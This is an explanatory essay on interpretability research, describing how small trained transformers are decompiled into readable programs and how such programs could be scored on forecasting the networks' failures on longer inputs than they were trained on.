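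Primitives replace only 34% of the learned `select` operations, 30% of the learned `project` operations and 19% of the learned per-position steps. The rest take some human interpretation. In the sorting program, for example, a learned table gives the highest scores to numbers slightly larger than the current one. If the input is 10 15 4 9 and the program has just written 4, most of the attention goes to 9. The result is a weighted average, which a learned per-position step turns into a clear choice. After 15 there is no larger number, so the attention spreads out, and the same step maps the resulting average to the end marker.

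Average match accuracy among the decompilable networks was 93% after the first stage of pruning and 95% after the substitutions, so simplification loses little accuracy by this measure. But it changes the evidence for the program. Before splitting and substitution, the remaining tables are products of the network's own weights. A primitive is a researcher's replacement, justified by the outputs still agreeing on the inputs used to check it.

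### Copying four tokens

The program for copying a string of distinct tokens consists entirely of primitives. Without the extra arguments for the start marker, separator and end marker, it amounts to this:

```
1. s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
2. a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
3. s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q))
4. a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
5. logits1 = project(inp=a2, op=(inp==out))
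6. prediction = softmax(logits1 + bias)
```

Suppose the input is 14 23 6 9. The program reads a start marker, the four numbers and a separator, then writes the copy one token at a time, adding each output to the input for the next prediction.

| Position | token | a1 (previous token) | a2 (fetched token) | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | start | | |
| 2 | 14 | start | | |
| 3 | 23 | 14 | | |
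| 4 | 6 | 23 | | |
| 5 | 9 | 6 | | |
| 6 | separator | 9 | 14 | 14 |
| 7 | 14 | separator | 23 | 23 |
| 8 | 23 | 14 | 6 | 6 |
| 9 | 6 | 23 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 9 | 6 | separator | end |

Line 1 gives each position a high score for the position before it, and line 2 copies that neighbour's token into a1. Position 4 holds a 6, for example, and its a1 is 23. (Position 1 has no neighbour to its left and can read only itself.)

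Line 3 finds positions whose a1 equals the current token. At position 7 the current token is 14, and only position 3 so far has 14 in a1. Line 4 fetches the token at position 3, which is 23. Line 5 passes it to the logit for 23, and line 6 predicts 23.

The two ends need special treatment. At the separator, extra entries for the markers make the program fetch the first number. At position 10, the search for a 9 in a1 leads to the separator, which isn't a number to copy, so the bias in line 6 makes the program predict the end marker.

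Bakalova identifies this as an "induction head", a mechanism known from earlier research on language models. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and retrieves the token that followed it. Zhou and colleagues had already proposed it as the RASP solution for copying without repeats, but here it was extracted automatically from a trained network.

According to the program, copying should also fail when a token repeats. On 14 23 14 9, the search for 14 finds two positions, and line 4 returns an even mixture of 23 and 9. Training included no such strings, so this is a testable prediction about unfamiliar inputs.

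Length can also matter because D-RASP keeps the transformer's exponential weights, whereas the original RASP selects positions outright. Suppose a matching pair scores 5 and every other pair scores 0. The match gets 94% of the weight among 10 positions but only 33% among 300. A D-RASP program with these scores would have a much weaker signal on long strings, as the network would, and could reproduce the resulting errors.

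Interpretability research more often produces a circuit, a graph of the network's important components and connections. Circuits are usually specific to a particular input length or template. In a circuit for this copying task, the final prediction would connect to every position, because the matching pair could be anywhere. The program replaces these connections with a single line that also runs on inputs of other lengths.

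### The link to C-RASP

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues prove that D-RASP defines exactly the same functions as C-RASP under three conditions: the D-RASP programs do not use `pos`, each entry in their `select` and `project` matrices is either −∞ or the logarithm of a positive rational number, and every aggregated or per-position result is rounded down to a fixed number of bits.

The logarithms make attention weights correspond to rational multiples of counts. If a selector scores every a as log 2 and every b as 0, each a counts twice, and the share of a's in the average is 2·#a / (2·#a + #b). This share is at least one half exactly when 2·#a − #b ≥ 0, which is a C-RASP condition. Rounding leaves finitely many possible values, so a C-RASP program can have a separate condition for each.

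In the other direction, a program can check the condition #open − #close ≥ 0 in three steps. A per-position step writes +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one, a uniform `aggregate` averages these numbers, and another per-position step checks the sign. The theorem needs rounding down because, at position 10,000, an excess of one closing bracket gives an average of −0.0001, which rounding to the nearest value could turn into zero.

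The theorem doesn't cover the copying program, which uses pos in line 1, but the program's rule of looking one position back resembles the local position rules that the theory of length generalisation allows.

### Other routes to a program

Before decompilation, researchers mostly reconstructed algorithms by hand, writing down a procedure that matched the effects of changing inputs and intervening on the model. This works on ordinary transformers and needs no assumption about layer norm. But Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, object that it takes considerable effort and still doesn't give a complete, faithful description. The result may also be a verbal account, which someone must turn into code before it can be used to forecast particular outputs. Li and colleagues' work on bracket strings produced a verbal account of this kind and didn't include a test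 on longer inputs.

Friedman and colleagues trained a network that is readable from the start. Their Transformer Programs store information in separate named variables instead of one mixed vector. Each basic attention head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value, and a table assigns one key value to each query value. The head then copies the value variable from the nearest position with the matching key, or from the first token if nothing matches. The steps that process each position separately are lookup tables.

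Gradient descent can't directly optimize a choice between discrete options, so training adjusts probabilities over the options and gradually concentrates them on one. After training, the researchers take the most probable option for each choice and translate the network into Python.

The Python code is exact by construction, but only for the final, discrete network. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, measured how much accuracy can fall when a network's soft choices are made discrete. Partway through training, one addition network with soft choices got 90.50% of answers completely right, while the program extracted from the same checkpoint got 14.16%. A forecaster using such code must therefore compare it with the discrete network, and the two will agree on every input.

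A person's summary of the code can still be wrong. Friedman and colleagues describe one head as reading the preceding token, and its code does map position 2 to position 1 and position 7 to position 6, but it maps position 9 to position 0. The code also lists positions one by one and stops at 9, so it contains no learned rule for longer inputs.

The best argument for Transformer Programs is that discrete code allows much stronger checks on short inputs. Lee and colleagues trained five networks to count how often each value occurs in a list, and found no errors when they tested them on all 335,922 lists of one to seven values drawn from six symbols. They note that such checks establish correctness only for the inputs tested, not for longer ones. They also trace individual errors through the code. However, the restrictions reduce accuracy. The best addition network in their baseline experiments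 got 75.12% of output tokens right but only 2.73% of complete answers.

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes the Discrete Transformer, which builds on this design but works with ordinary numbers, including fractions. Attention moves single numbers between positions, and small networks applied at each position, usually with two inputs, do the arithmetic.

The extracted code is not guaranteed to match the transformer exactly. To describe an attention head, the researchers test whether it mostly reads from a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest value in a window. To describe a per-position network, they record its inputs and outputs and search for a formula that fits. For the parity of the last two bits, the extracted code simplifies, after rounding, to yₜ = xₜ + xₜ₋₁ − 2xₜxₜ₋₁, which is exactly right for bits. Formulas like this are much easier to read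 than tables. Most of the extracted programs solve their tasks perfectly on the test data.

Zhang and colleagues use sequences of length 10 unless they specify otherwise, and report no tests on longer inputs. Their program for running totals computes each new total by adding the current total to the number nine positions back. This works because the ten input numbers come first and the totals follow, which puts the next number to add nine positions back. With 20 input numbers, it would be 19 positions back, so the program would add the twelfth number when it should add the second. A test on 20 numbers could check whether the network makes the same error.

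## Keeping the longer inputs out of the extraction

Extracting a program involves many decisions, such as which connections to cut, which constants to replace them with and which candidate program to keep. Researchers make each decision by comparing candidates with the network on a set of inputs. If that set includes long inputs, the final program will tend to match the network on them because researchers selected it for that match, so its outputs there are no longer a forecast.

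Suppose a network accepts bracket strings nested up to 40 deep and rejects deeper ones. Strings of up to 50 brackets can't nest more than 25 deep, so every program with a depth limit of 25 or more matches the network on them. Strings of 150 brackets can nest up to 75 deep, so the 51 programs with limits from 25 to 75 agree on all the short strings but disagree on some longer ones. A researcher who is allowed to test deep strings during extraction will settle on a limit of 40 and report near-perfect agreement up to length 150. That agreement is evidence of understanding only if the researcher had to find the limit in the network's weights, without testing deep strings.

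*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves that if a simplified explanation is wrong in a region that training inputs rarely reach, a modest shift towards that region exposes the error. For example, if a program and a network disagree only on a kind of string that makes up 0.5% of the training distribution but 40% of the longer inputs, their agreement falls from 99.5% on the training distribution to 60% on the longer inputs. The theorem doesn't establish whether greater length is a shift of this kind for a given network, so researchers have to test that.

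### How long inputs influence a program

Longer inputs enter the extraction most directly through fitting. In decompilation, researchers train the gates, the replacement constants and the normalisation constants to keep the pruned network's outputs close to the original's, so every long input in the training set affects their values.

Selection is easier to overlook. A researcher could fit twenty programs to short inputs only and keep the one that best matches the network at length 150. The long inputs would not have affected any number inside the program, but they would have affected which program was chosen. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues make such choices throughout their pipeline. They search for sparsity penalties that produce programs at different levels of match accuracy, and carry the most efficient runs into the next stage of pruning. They replace a per-position step with a primitive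 only if match accuracy stays at 90% or more, and they replace a matrix only if the program keeps at least 95% of the match accuracy it had after pruning.

Researchers can also bring in knowledge of the correct algorithm through the library of primitives. One primitive in the decompilation library compares the shares of zeros and ones in the input, and the researchers try it only when the alphabet consists of 0 and 1. They probably included it with tasks such as binary majority in mind. They also suggest adding new primitives after inspecting an unexplained step by hand. They accept a primitive only if it matches the network, but several may match on short inputs, and a person who knows the task will naturally prefer the one that solves it at every length.

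The scale of the primitives matters too. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues multiply the matrices in their library by 10,000, so that attention goes almost entirely to the selected positions. A learned score of 5 for a matching pair loses most of its influence when there are 300 competing positions, but a score of 10,000 does not. Replacing the learned table with the primitive therefore removes one way a network could fail on longer inputs. They point out that the learned tables often have large entries as well, in which case the replacement does little harm. It still biases the program towards correct answers at lengths where the network may be making errors.

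When a matrix fits no primitive, the researchers train its entries to be sparse whole numbers while minimising what they call "the original task loss". If that means the loss used to train the network, it rewards correct answers, whereas the loss used for pruning rewards agreement with the network. They stop if match accuracy falls by more than 9% of its earlier value. If the network errs on 2% of its inputs, the extracted version could therefore reproduce none of those errors and still stay within the limit.

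Human choices also shape the programs that Zhang and colleagues extract from the Discrete Transformer. They find that attention heads matching neither of their two expected patterns are redundant or negligible in their benchmark, but they base this on validation data. A head that has no effect on short sequences could matter on longer ones, and code that omits it would then give wrong outputs without warning.

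To prevent all this, researchers should fix the program, the library, the thresholds, the rule for choosing one program from several, the test lengths and the scoring method before they look at longer inputs. Publishing a cryptographic hash of the files would let others verify that nothing changed afterwards. Ideally, the people extracting the program wouldn't know how accurate the network is on long inputs, because if they know that it is always right, they can forecast its outputs by solving the task. Li and colleagues come close to this arrangement by predicting a network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs using only its internal activity on familiar ones.

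### What the decompilation study measured

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens, but ran the extraction on inputs of up to 150. For most tasks they spread the lengths evenly over that range, so about two thirds of the extraction inputs were longer than any used in training. They then measured match accuracy on random samples from the same range of lengths. The agreement at lengths 51 to 150 is therefore a fit to lengths the extraction had already used, and they did not forecast behaviour at any other lengths.

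The fit is still informative, because a short program can't memorise much. The six-line program for copying distinct tokens uses two selector matrices and one output matrix. The library offers ten primitives for each selector and three for the output matrix, and the researchers choose separately for ordinary tokens and special markers. That gives 100 × 100 × 9 = 90,000 combinations, leaving aside the bias and which connections survive pruning. By a standard statistical bound, 5,000 random test strings would be enough to measure the match accuracy of all 90,000 to within about four percentage points, with 95% confidence. A 95% match by the best of them could not be due to luck. So the match figures are probably accurate for the lengths they cover, but they don't show whether someone working only with short inputs would have arrived at the same program.

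The researchers used long inputs because they wanted programs that match the network both inside and outside its training distribution. They add that programs extracted only at training lengths wouldn't help explain why generalisation fails, because such programs don't match the network on longer inputs.

This makes sense given their main question, which is whether a network that generalises contains one short program that works at every length. It is a less convincing reason for not running the strict test, because a program extracted from short inputs may fail to match the network on longer ones, and that would be an important result. A stricter version would also need little extra work, since one could extract the program from inputs of up to 100 tokens, freeze it, and compare it with the network at lengths 101 to 150. Before any primitives are substituted, the tables in a D-RASP program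 are products of the network's weights, so they already have entries for positions that the extraction never used.

### Six networks that fail on longer inputs

The study's closest approach to the strict test is in an appendix. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues wondered whether some networks resisted extraction only because the program had to reproduce messy behaviour on long inputs. They selected the networks with nearly perfect accuracy up to length 50 and poor accuracy at lengths 101 to 150, and found six. Judging by the published accuracies, five of them are these:

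| Task | Up to 50 | 51–100 | 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 100.0% | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Copying distinct tokens | 100.0% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| Copying distinct tokens, stopped early in training | 99.4% | 93.7% | 50.8% |
| Copying distinct tokens in reverse | 100.0% | 40.7% | 0.0% |
| Copying strings with distinct adjacent pairs | 100.0% | 46.7% | 0.0% |

The sixth appears to be a network for copying strings made from two symbols, which also scores 0% at the longest lengths. An answer counts as correct only if every token is right, so a network that scores 0% may still get most tokens right.

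For each network, the researchers ran the first stage of pruning twice, once on inputs of up to 150 tokens and once on inputs of up to 50. By this stage, the fixed linear step has already replaced layer normalisation. None of the six networks kept a match accuracy of 90% on the full range, but three did on the short inputs. For the other three, match accuracy on short inputs stayed near zero once the linear step was in place, even though the networks solve their tasks almost perfectly at these lengths. This method therefore can't reduce what those three networks compute to a short program, even on familiar inputs.

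The three successes matter more for the test. The researchers say the resulting programs can't explain the failures at greater lengths, because layer normalisation starts to play an important role on longer inputs and the programs' outputs don't match the networks' there.

The mismatch could arise because the extracted program scales every vector by a constant fitted to short inputs, whatever the spread of its entries. When an attention head averages n unrelated vectors, the result shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so going from 50 tokens to 150 makes it about 1.7 times smaller. The network's normalisation rescales the vector to account for its new size, but the program keeps using the same constant. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues don't trace the mismatch to a specific cause like this one.

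Their report omits much of what a forecasting test would record. The published curves show match accuracy for the first stage of pruning, measured on the same range of lengths used for pruning. The report gives no match accuracy at lengths 51 to 150 for the programs extracted from short inputs. The researchers write that one could "probably" get interpretable programs from these networks, which suggests that they did not turn all of them into readable code. Elsewhere they say, more cautiously, that such a program "might not" match beyond the training lengths.

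Running the three programs once on longer inputs would be especially useful because it would help to distinguish two problems that an engineer would repair differently. If the programs give correct answers, the network has learned a sound procedure that layer normalisation disrupts at greater lengths. If they give wrong answers that differ from the network's, they were probably never good descriptions of its procedure.

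The range from 51 to 100 looks best for such a test. Four of the five networks in the table answer between 8% and 47% of inputs there correctly, so a program would have to forecast many failures as well as many successes.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues also don't report trying extraction from short inputs on the networks that do generalise. Research on a different kind of simplification gives a reason to doubt that it would work, even though these networks' behaviour doesn't change much with length.

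### Simplifications that fit only familiar inputs

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a simplified version of a network still behaves like the original on unfamiliar inputs. The main experiments use two-layer transformers trained on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested at most ten deep. The network predicts which type of closing bracket comes next, and the researchers score only closing brackets at least ten positions away from their matching opening brackets.

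The second attention layer finds the most recent unmatched opening bracket by comparing two vectors, a query at the current position and a key at each earlier one. The researchers simplified this comparison in three ways:

- Dimensionality reduction keeps only the few directions along which the queries and keys vary most.
- Clustering replaces each query or key with the centre of the nearest group.
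- One-hot attention gives all the weight to the highest-scoring position.

They fitted the directions and clusters to 1,000 training strings. One-hot attention needs no data.

The simplified network, which kept only four of the 32 dimensions, made nearly the same predictions as the original on strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On strings with new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network's predictions differed considerably from the original's. A program extracted from short inputs could likewise match the network on short inputs but not on long ones, even if the network itself handles long ones well.

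The researchers traced part of the gap to information missing from the simplified vectors. Matching brackets always have an even number of positions between them, so whether the depth is odd or even is a prominent feature of the queries and keys. The simplified versions preserve this feature but blur the exact depth, which familiar strings rarely require. As a result, they tend to choose a bracket whose depth is off by an even number.

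One-hot attention had the opposite effect. The simplified network closely matched the original except on strings nested more deeply than in training, where it did slightly better than the original's accuracy of about 75%. In some of these cases, the original gives the correct bracket the highest score but still gives too much attention to others, which one-hot attention prevents. The decompilation library's scaled-up matrices sharpen attention in much the same way, so programs built from them may also make a network seem to generalise better than it does.

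The researchers also compared the two networks' errors, using a version with eight dimensions. On strings deeper than those in training, both networks made similar errors at shallow positions, where they tended to attend to a bracket two levels too high or too low. Beyond depth ten their error patterns diverged, and at depths of 11 and 12 the original often succeeded where the simplified version failed. The simplified version could explain some mistakes at familiar depths but not those at unfamiliar ones, which is the paper's most discouraging result for forecasting failures.

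Further experiments varied the task and the kind of shift:

| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | Agreement compared with familiar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Brackets | new patterns | considerably lower |
| Brackets | deeper nesting | considerably lower |
| Java code | JavaScript, PHP and Go | lower |
| Java code | deeper nesting | no clear difference |
| Instructions turned into commands | a verb in new combinations | no clear difference |
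| Instructions turned into commands | longer sequences | slightly but consistently lower |

These results apply to dimensionality reduction and, except on code, to clustering. The last row is closest to the forecasting test. The network trained on sequences of up to 26 tokens and was right on about 60% of sequences of 26 to 40 tokens. The gap was small, but the researchers simplified only one attention head at a time and warn that simplifying a whole circuit might have a larger effect.

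On code, the gap was small when the network had to predict spaces and keywords, and larger for closing brackets and names that had appeared earlier in the file. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% for Java and to as little as 61% for other languages. That head seems to be part of an induction head, the copying mechanism that decompilation recovered as a six-line program. Agreement was also lower overall on characters that the original network got wrong, so a simplified model may be least reliable on the cases a failure forecast is meant to predict.

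Dimensionality reduction keeps whatever varies most, regardless of its effect on the output, while the causal pruning used in decompilation keeps whatever affects the output. Pruning should therefore be less likely to discard a feature that varies little but is essential. But it can only detect effects that occur on the inputs used for pruning, so a part that matters only on long inputs would still be missing from a program extracted from short ones.

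Friedman and colleagues consider whether fitting the simplification to unfamiliar data as well would close the gap. They expect it to help in some cases, though a feature might still be too weak for the method to keep. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) tests adaptation in a small network with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the network's internal activity as a combination of a few hopefully meaningful parts. An autoencoder fitted to familiar data became steadily less faithful as the inputs moved further from the training distribution, but adapting it to the shift brought the loss of faithfulness close to zero. Such adaptation can help describe a network's behaviour on new inputs that are already available, but it can't help forecast that behaviour, because a forecaster has no such inputs to adapt to.

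*Position* (2026), which argues that a science of AI must study how networks train, warns that explanations can create an illusion of understanding if they are checked only on the distribution they were derived from. It concludes that researchers should use explanations to predict when a model will generalise and when it will fail.

### When only successful networks yield programs

Decompilation works mainly on networks that stay accurate on longer inputs. Bakalova describes the project as rewriting "length-generalizable Transformers" into programs. Such networks are difficult to test this way because they have few failures to forecast. One of the networks that find the most frequent letter averages about 99.4% accuracy over lengths up to 150. It would make about six errors on a sample of 1,000 strings, and collecting 100 errors would take roughly 16,000 strings.

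Huang, Bakalova and colleagues reply that we shouldn't expect to extract programs from networks that fail to generalise, because such networks probably rely on heuristics that no short program can express. They regard the failed extraction as "an interesting scientific insight" about transformers, not a failure of the method.

Most of the networks without a program still needed a large share of their connections to preserve their outputs, even when the original layer normalisation was kept and only connections were removed. Tangled computation therefore seems to be a real property of many of these networks, and the linear replacement for layer normalisation can't be the whole explanation.

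But a failed extraction can have other causes, as the researchers acknowledge. They trained networks on bracket strings with depth limits of 2, 3, 4 and 12, and all four were at least 97% accurate at lengths 101 to 150. The method extracted programs with similar algorithms from three of them, but it extracted none from the network with a limit of 3, because that network failed the layer-normalisation requirement. This seems at least as likely to reflect a limitation of the method as a quite different and more complicated solution in the network. The researchers consider such cases uncommon because the requirement tends to hold for networks that generalise, but that doesn't show how often the method misses a short program in a network that fails the requirement.

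The six-network experiment also limits the value of the reply. Three networks that fail badly on long inputs passed the first stage of extraction when the researchers used only short ones. Someone without access to longer inputs could have wrongly taken this as a sign that all three would generalise. A failed extraction on inputs of up to 150 tokens is more closely associated with poor generalisation, but anyone who has those inputs can measure the network's accuracy on them directly. A failed extraction also doesn't show which inputs the network will get wrong.

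So the reply is a reasonable defence of the method. The failed extractions fit the idea that networks generalise when they contain short programs, but these extractions can't replace a forecast of failure.

One way around the difficulty is to train networks that are likely to learn a short but wrong program. Training data that permit a shortcut, such as counting sequences of a single length, might produce them. Another is to keep the successful networks and choose inputs on which their programs fail. The copying program is a good candidate. On the input 14 23 14 9, it gives equal weight to 23 and 9 after writing the first 14, because both follow a 14 in the input. If the network writes 9, it will then stop, having skipped half of the string. If it writes 23, it will next write 14 and again weigh the tokens that follow a 14. By then 23 follows a 14 twice, once in the input and once in the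 output, and 9 does so only once, so the network will write 23 again and keep repeating 14 23.

The program therefore forecasts that the network will either skip the section between the two 14s or repeat it indefinitely. The same reasoning applies to a 60-token string with one repeated token. If the network copied such strings without error, that would refute the program.

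## Scoring the forecast

Researchers score a forecast by comparing the program's stored outputs with the network's and summarizing the comparison in a few numbers. The choice of numbers matters because, on the most obvious one, a program that predicts none of the network's failures can score better than one that predicts half of them.

### Match accuracy

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues use match accuracy. Over m inputs it is

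match accuracy = (1/m) Σₓ 1[Pₜ(x) = Nₜ(x) at every scored position t],

where Pₜ(x) and Nₜ(x) are the symbols to which the program and the network give the highest probability at position t, and 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The scored positions are those that counted in training. For the most frequent letter there is only one, at the separator. For copying n tokens there are n + 1, because the network must also predict the end marker. For formal languages, the program and the network must agree at every position on whether each symbol may come next.

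The researchers chose their 90% threshold "based on common sense". Two of their published programs fall below it once primitives replace learned parts. A counting program drops from 94% to 86%, and one that solves three interleaved majority problems drops from 92% to 80%.

The score also mixes training lengths with longer ones. If lengths are spread evenly from 1 to 150, a program that matches the network on every input up to length 50 needs to match it on only 85% of the longer ones to reach 90% overall. A forecasting test should leave out the training lengths and report a separate score for each range of longer ones.

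### Whole answers and single tokens

Because one disagreement spoils a whole answer, match accuracy falls with length even if the program describes each step equally well. If disagreements occur independently, the share of fully matching answers in a copying task is:

| Agreement per token | 50 tokens | 100 tokens | 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| 99% | 60% | 36% | 22% |

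A program with 99.9% agreement per token would pass the threshold at length 100 and fail it at length 150. Real disagreements probably cluster in certain strings, so whole-string agreement would decline less steeply with length. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener et al., 2024) describes a similar effect on task accuracy. In networks trained to copy strings of up to 300 letters, accuracy on whole strings jumped during training, partly because of this way of scoring, while accuracy on single letters rose more smoothly.

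Scoring single tokens has the opposite weakness. Suppose a network makes one mistake in every string of 150 tokens. A correct copying program matches it on 150 of the 151 scored tokens, or 99.3%, but predicts none of its mistakes. The same program scores 0% on whole strings. It is best to report both scores and the position of the first disagreement.

Researchers also have to decide what the network reads while it answers. The definition of match accuracy suggests that the program and the network predict each token after reading the correct answer up to that point. In ordinary use, a network reads its own earlier output, so one wrong token can change all the tokens after it. The two set-ups agree on whether a whole answer is correct, but they can produce different wrong answers, so a failure forecast has to specify the set-up.

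### A constructed example

The numbers in this example are invented. A network answers 1,000 long inputs and gets 900 right. Program A is the correct algorithm for the task. Program B comes from the network's weights. It agrees with the network on 840 of the 900 successes and gives the same wrong output as the network on 50 of the 100 failures. On the other 50 failures, B gives the correct answer.

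A program forecasts a failure whenever its output differs from the correct answer. B forecasts failure on 110 inputs. The network fails on 50 of them, all of which B gets exactly right, and succeeds on the other 60.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the 900 successes | 100% | 93.3% |
| Agreement on the 100 errors | 0% | 50% |
| Match accuracy | 90.0% | 89.0% |
| Failures forecast | 0 | 110 |
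| Forecast failures that occur | none | 50 (45%) |

A passes the 90% threshold and B doesn't, although only B can forecast failures. Of the 110 inputs that B predicts will fail, 50 do, whereas 110 inputs picked at random would include about 11 failures. B also correctly predicts the model's wrong output in each of those 50 cases.

The difference in match accuracy between programs A and B isn't reliable. On 110 inputs, only one of the two programs matches the network. A matches on 60 of these and B on 50, and chance could easily produce a split that uneven.

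Match accuracy gives successes nine times the weight of errors here, because there are nine times as many of them. Studies should therefore report agreement on successes and on errors separately. They should also report false alarms, since a program could catch many errors by forecasting an error on almost every input.

### What a program has to beat

The correct algorithm is the most important baseline. If each input has one correct answer, the algorithm's match accuracy equals the network's task accuracy. Averaging each network's accuracy over the three length ranges that Huang, Bakalova and colleagues report therefore gives this baseline for the published programs.

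| Task | Match accuracy of the extracted program | Match accuracy of the correct algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 90% | 99.3% |
| Copying strings with distinct adjacent pairs | 91% | 99.9% |
| Most frequent letter, one-layer network | 99% | 99.4% |
| Most frequent letter, four-layer network | 100% | 99.9% |

The study rounds the extracted programs' scores to whole percentages, so the last two rows are effectively ties. In the first two rows, the correct algorithm does far better. The extracted sorting program gets only 90% of answers right, so most of its mismatches with the network are its own mistakes. It may still be the better account of how the network sorts, since it comes from the weights, but its match accuracy isn't evidence of that.

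If a network generalises perfectly, the correct algorithm predicts its outputs with 100% accuracy, so an extracted program can at best tie with that algorithm. For example, the network that finds the more frequent of two bits is right on 100% of inputs in every range, and the extracted program matches it on 100%. This match confirms that the program solves the task, which anyone could check without the network.

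A rule that uses only length, such as "the network fails on every input longer than its training inputs", can also be hard to beat. For the counting network that scores 24% at lengths 51 to 100 and 0% beyond, the rule forecasts every failure, and 88% of its failure forecasts are correct. For the network whose training on copying distinct tokens ended early, only 28% of the rule's failure forecasts are correct, which leaves a program much more room to do better. Researchers can remove the rule's advantage by comparing inputs of the same length, since it makes the same forecast for all of them.

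The third baseline is the network's own confidence. For a one-token answer, this is the probability the network gives to its top choice, and for a longer answer one can multiply the probabilities of the chosen tokens. For a fair comparison in the constructed example, one would flag the 110 inputs on which the network is least confident. If 60 of those inputs were failures, confidence would predict failures better than program B does.

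Confidence isn't a forecast in the strict sense, because one has to run the network to obtain it. But for someone who can run the network cheaply and only wants to know which answers to distrust, confidence may be enough. (Methods that predict whether a language model's answer is correct raise the same issue.)

### Scoring the program's length

An exact D-RASP translation of the network would beat all these baselines without explaining anything, so a score has to take the program's length into account.

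Huang, Bakalova and colleagues plot match accuracy against lines of code for their pruning runs. They keep a run only if no other run has both fewer lines and higher accuracy. To spread the runs out, they first measure the accuracy of a network with no attention or per-position layers, which can use only the current token and its position. They divide the range between that accuracy and a perfect score into ten intervals and look for a penalty that produces a run in each. A steep curve that flattens early indicates that a few lines account for most of the behaviour.

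Their rule of selecting the shortest program above the 90% threshold can discard the lines most useful for forecasting failures. If a network is right 95% of the time, a three-line program might match 95% of its outputs by solving the task, while a ten-line program matches 98% by also reproducing some of the network's errors, and the rule would pick the three-line program. A second curve of agreement on the network's errors against program length would show what the extra seven lines add.

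Lines of code are also a crude measure, because one line can contain a huge table. The nine-line program for copying strings with distinct adjacent pairs has a variable with an entry for every combination of three symbols. With 16 symbols, the variable has at least 4,096 entries, so the table that compares two such variables has almost 17 million. A person can describe this table's pattern in a sentence, but a table of 17 million arbitrary numbers would also count as one line.

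One could instead count the bits needed to write down the whole program. Choosing one of ten primitives takes about 3.3 bits, whereas an arbitrary table needs bits for every entry. This would penalise a program whose tables contain a copy of the network.

### A failure forecast from the copying program

The six-line program for copying distinct tokens gives a forecast that researchers can score exactly. On the input 14 23 14 9, the program's attention splits after the first 14, so a network that reads its own output should either skip part of the string or repeat it indefinitely.

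Suppose instead that the network reads the correct answer so far before each prediction. The program then forecasts trouble at two points:

| Correct answer so far | Tokens that have followed a 14 | Program's forecast | Correct next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 23, 9 | tie between 23 and 9 | 23 |
| 14 23 14 | 23, 9, 23 | 23 | 9 |

At the second point, 23 gets two thirds of the weight, so the forecast is 23, which is wrong. The network should therefore fail to copy the whole string even if it resolves the earlier tie correctly. For the same reason, the program forecasts that the network will miscopy every string, whatever its length, in which one token occurs twice, different tokens follow the two occurrences, and neither occurrence comes last.

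The tie allows a further check. The program compares the current token with the tokens before each position, without using position numbers. So if the network ranks 23 above 9 on 14 23 14 9, it should do the same on 14 9 14 23. If it always ranked the earlier continuation higher, it would be using information that the program leaves out.

The forecast could be wrong. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines induction heads broadly enough to include those that match several recent tokens. A head that matched two recent tokens would distinguish the second 14 from the first, because the second comes after a 23, and would correctly choose 9. Training on strings without repeats doesn't reward learning this, but doesn't rule it out.

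The network is also unlikely to learn to reliably prefer the latest occurrence. According to *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?*, C-RASP with positional operations can't express retrieval of the token that followed the last of several matches. Even if a network learned to do this on short strings, the theory gives no reason to expect it to do so on longer ones.

No one appears to have published this test on a network with an extracted copying program. In the closest experiment, Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers with about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of letters, in which single letters often repeat. They suspected that these networks look up the last few letters instead of just one, so they put duplicate sequences in the test strings. Copying stayed accurate with duplicates of up to four letters but became less accurate with duplicates of five or more,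 as one would expect if the networks look up about five letters at a time.

This supports the general idea that copying by lookup fails when the lookup has two matches. It doesn't test the six-line program, because the networks, the training data and the number of letters matched are all different. Jelassi and colleagues also scored only whether the copy was correct, not whether the network continued from the wrong duplicate.

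"Repeat After Me" constructs a transformer that copies a string by looking up sequences of n letters, and proves that its error rate is below the probability that the string repeats such a sequence. Longer strings are more likely to contain a repeat, so errors can become more frequent with length. For random strings of L letters from an alphabet of D, the probability of a repeat is below L²/Dⁿ. With 26 letters and n = 5, this bound is 0.02% at length 50 and 8.4% at length 1,000. A researcher who knew only the mechanism could therefore forecast that errors will stay rare until strings are long, and that they will occur in strings with a repeated n-letter sequence.

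The network that copies distinct tokens has an alphabet of 150 numbers, so every string of more than 150 tokens must repeat at least one. A network of this design with a larger window would have to handle repeats in all such strings.

### How many inputs to test

The number of errors in the sample matters more than the number of inputs. In the constructed example, 1,000 inputs are enough to estimate match accuracy to within about two percentage points, with 95% confidence. Only 100 of those inputs are errors, so if agreement on errors is 50%, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 60%. Estimating it to within five points would take about 400 errors, which for this network means 4,000 inputs.

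Jelassi and colleagues test on ten batches of 128 strings. A network that is 99% accurate would get about 13 of those 1,280 strings wrong. If a program matches half of those errors, its true match rate could be anywhere between roughly 25% and 75%.

Researchers can save effort by running the program on a very large set of inputs and then running the network only on those where the program forecasts a failure. This measures how often the network fails when the program forecasts that it will, even if failures are rare. It can't measure how many failures the program misses, because that requires running the network on a random sample of all inputs.

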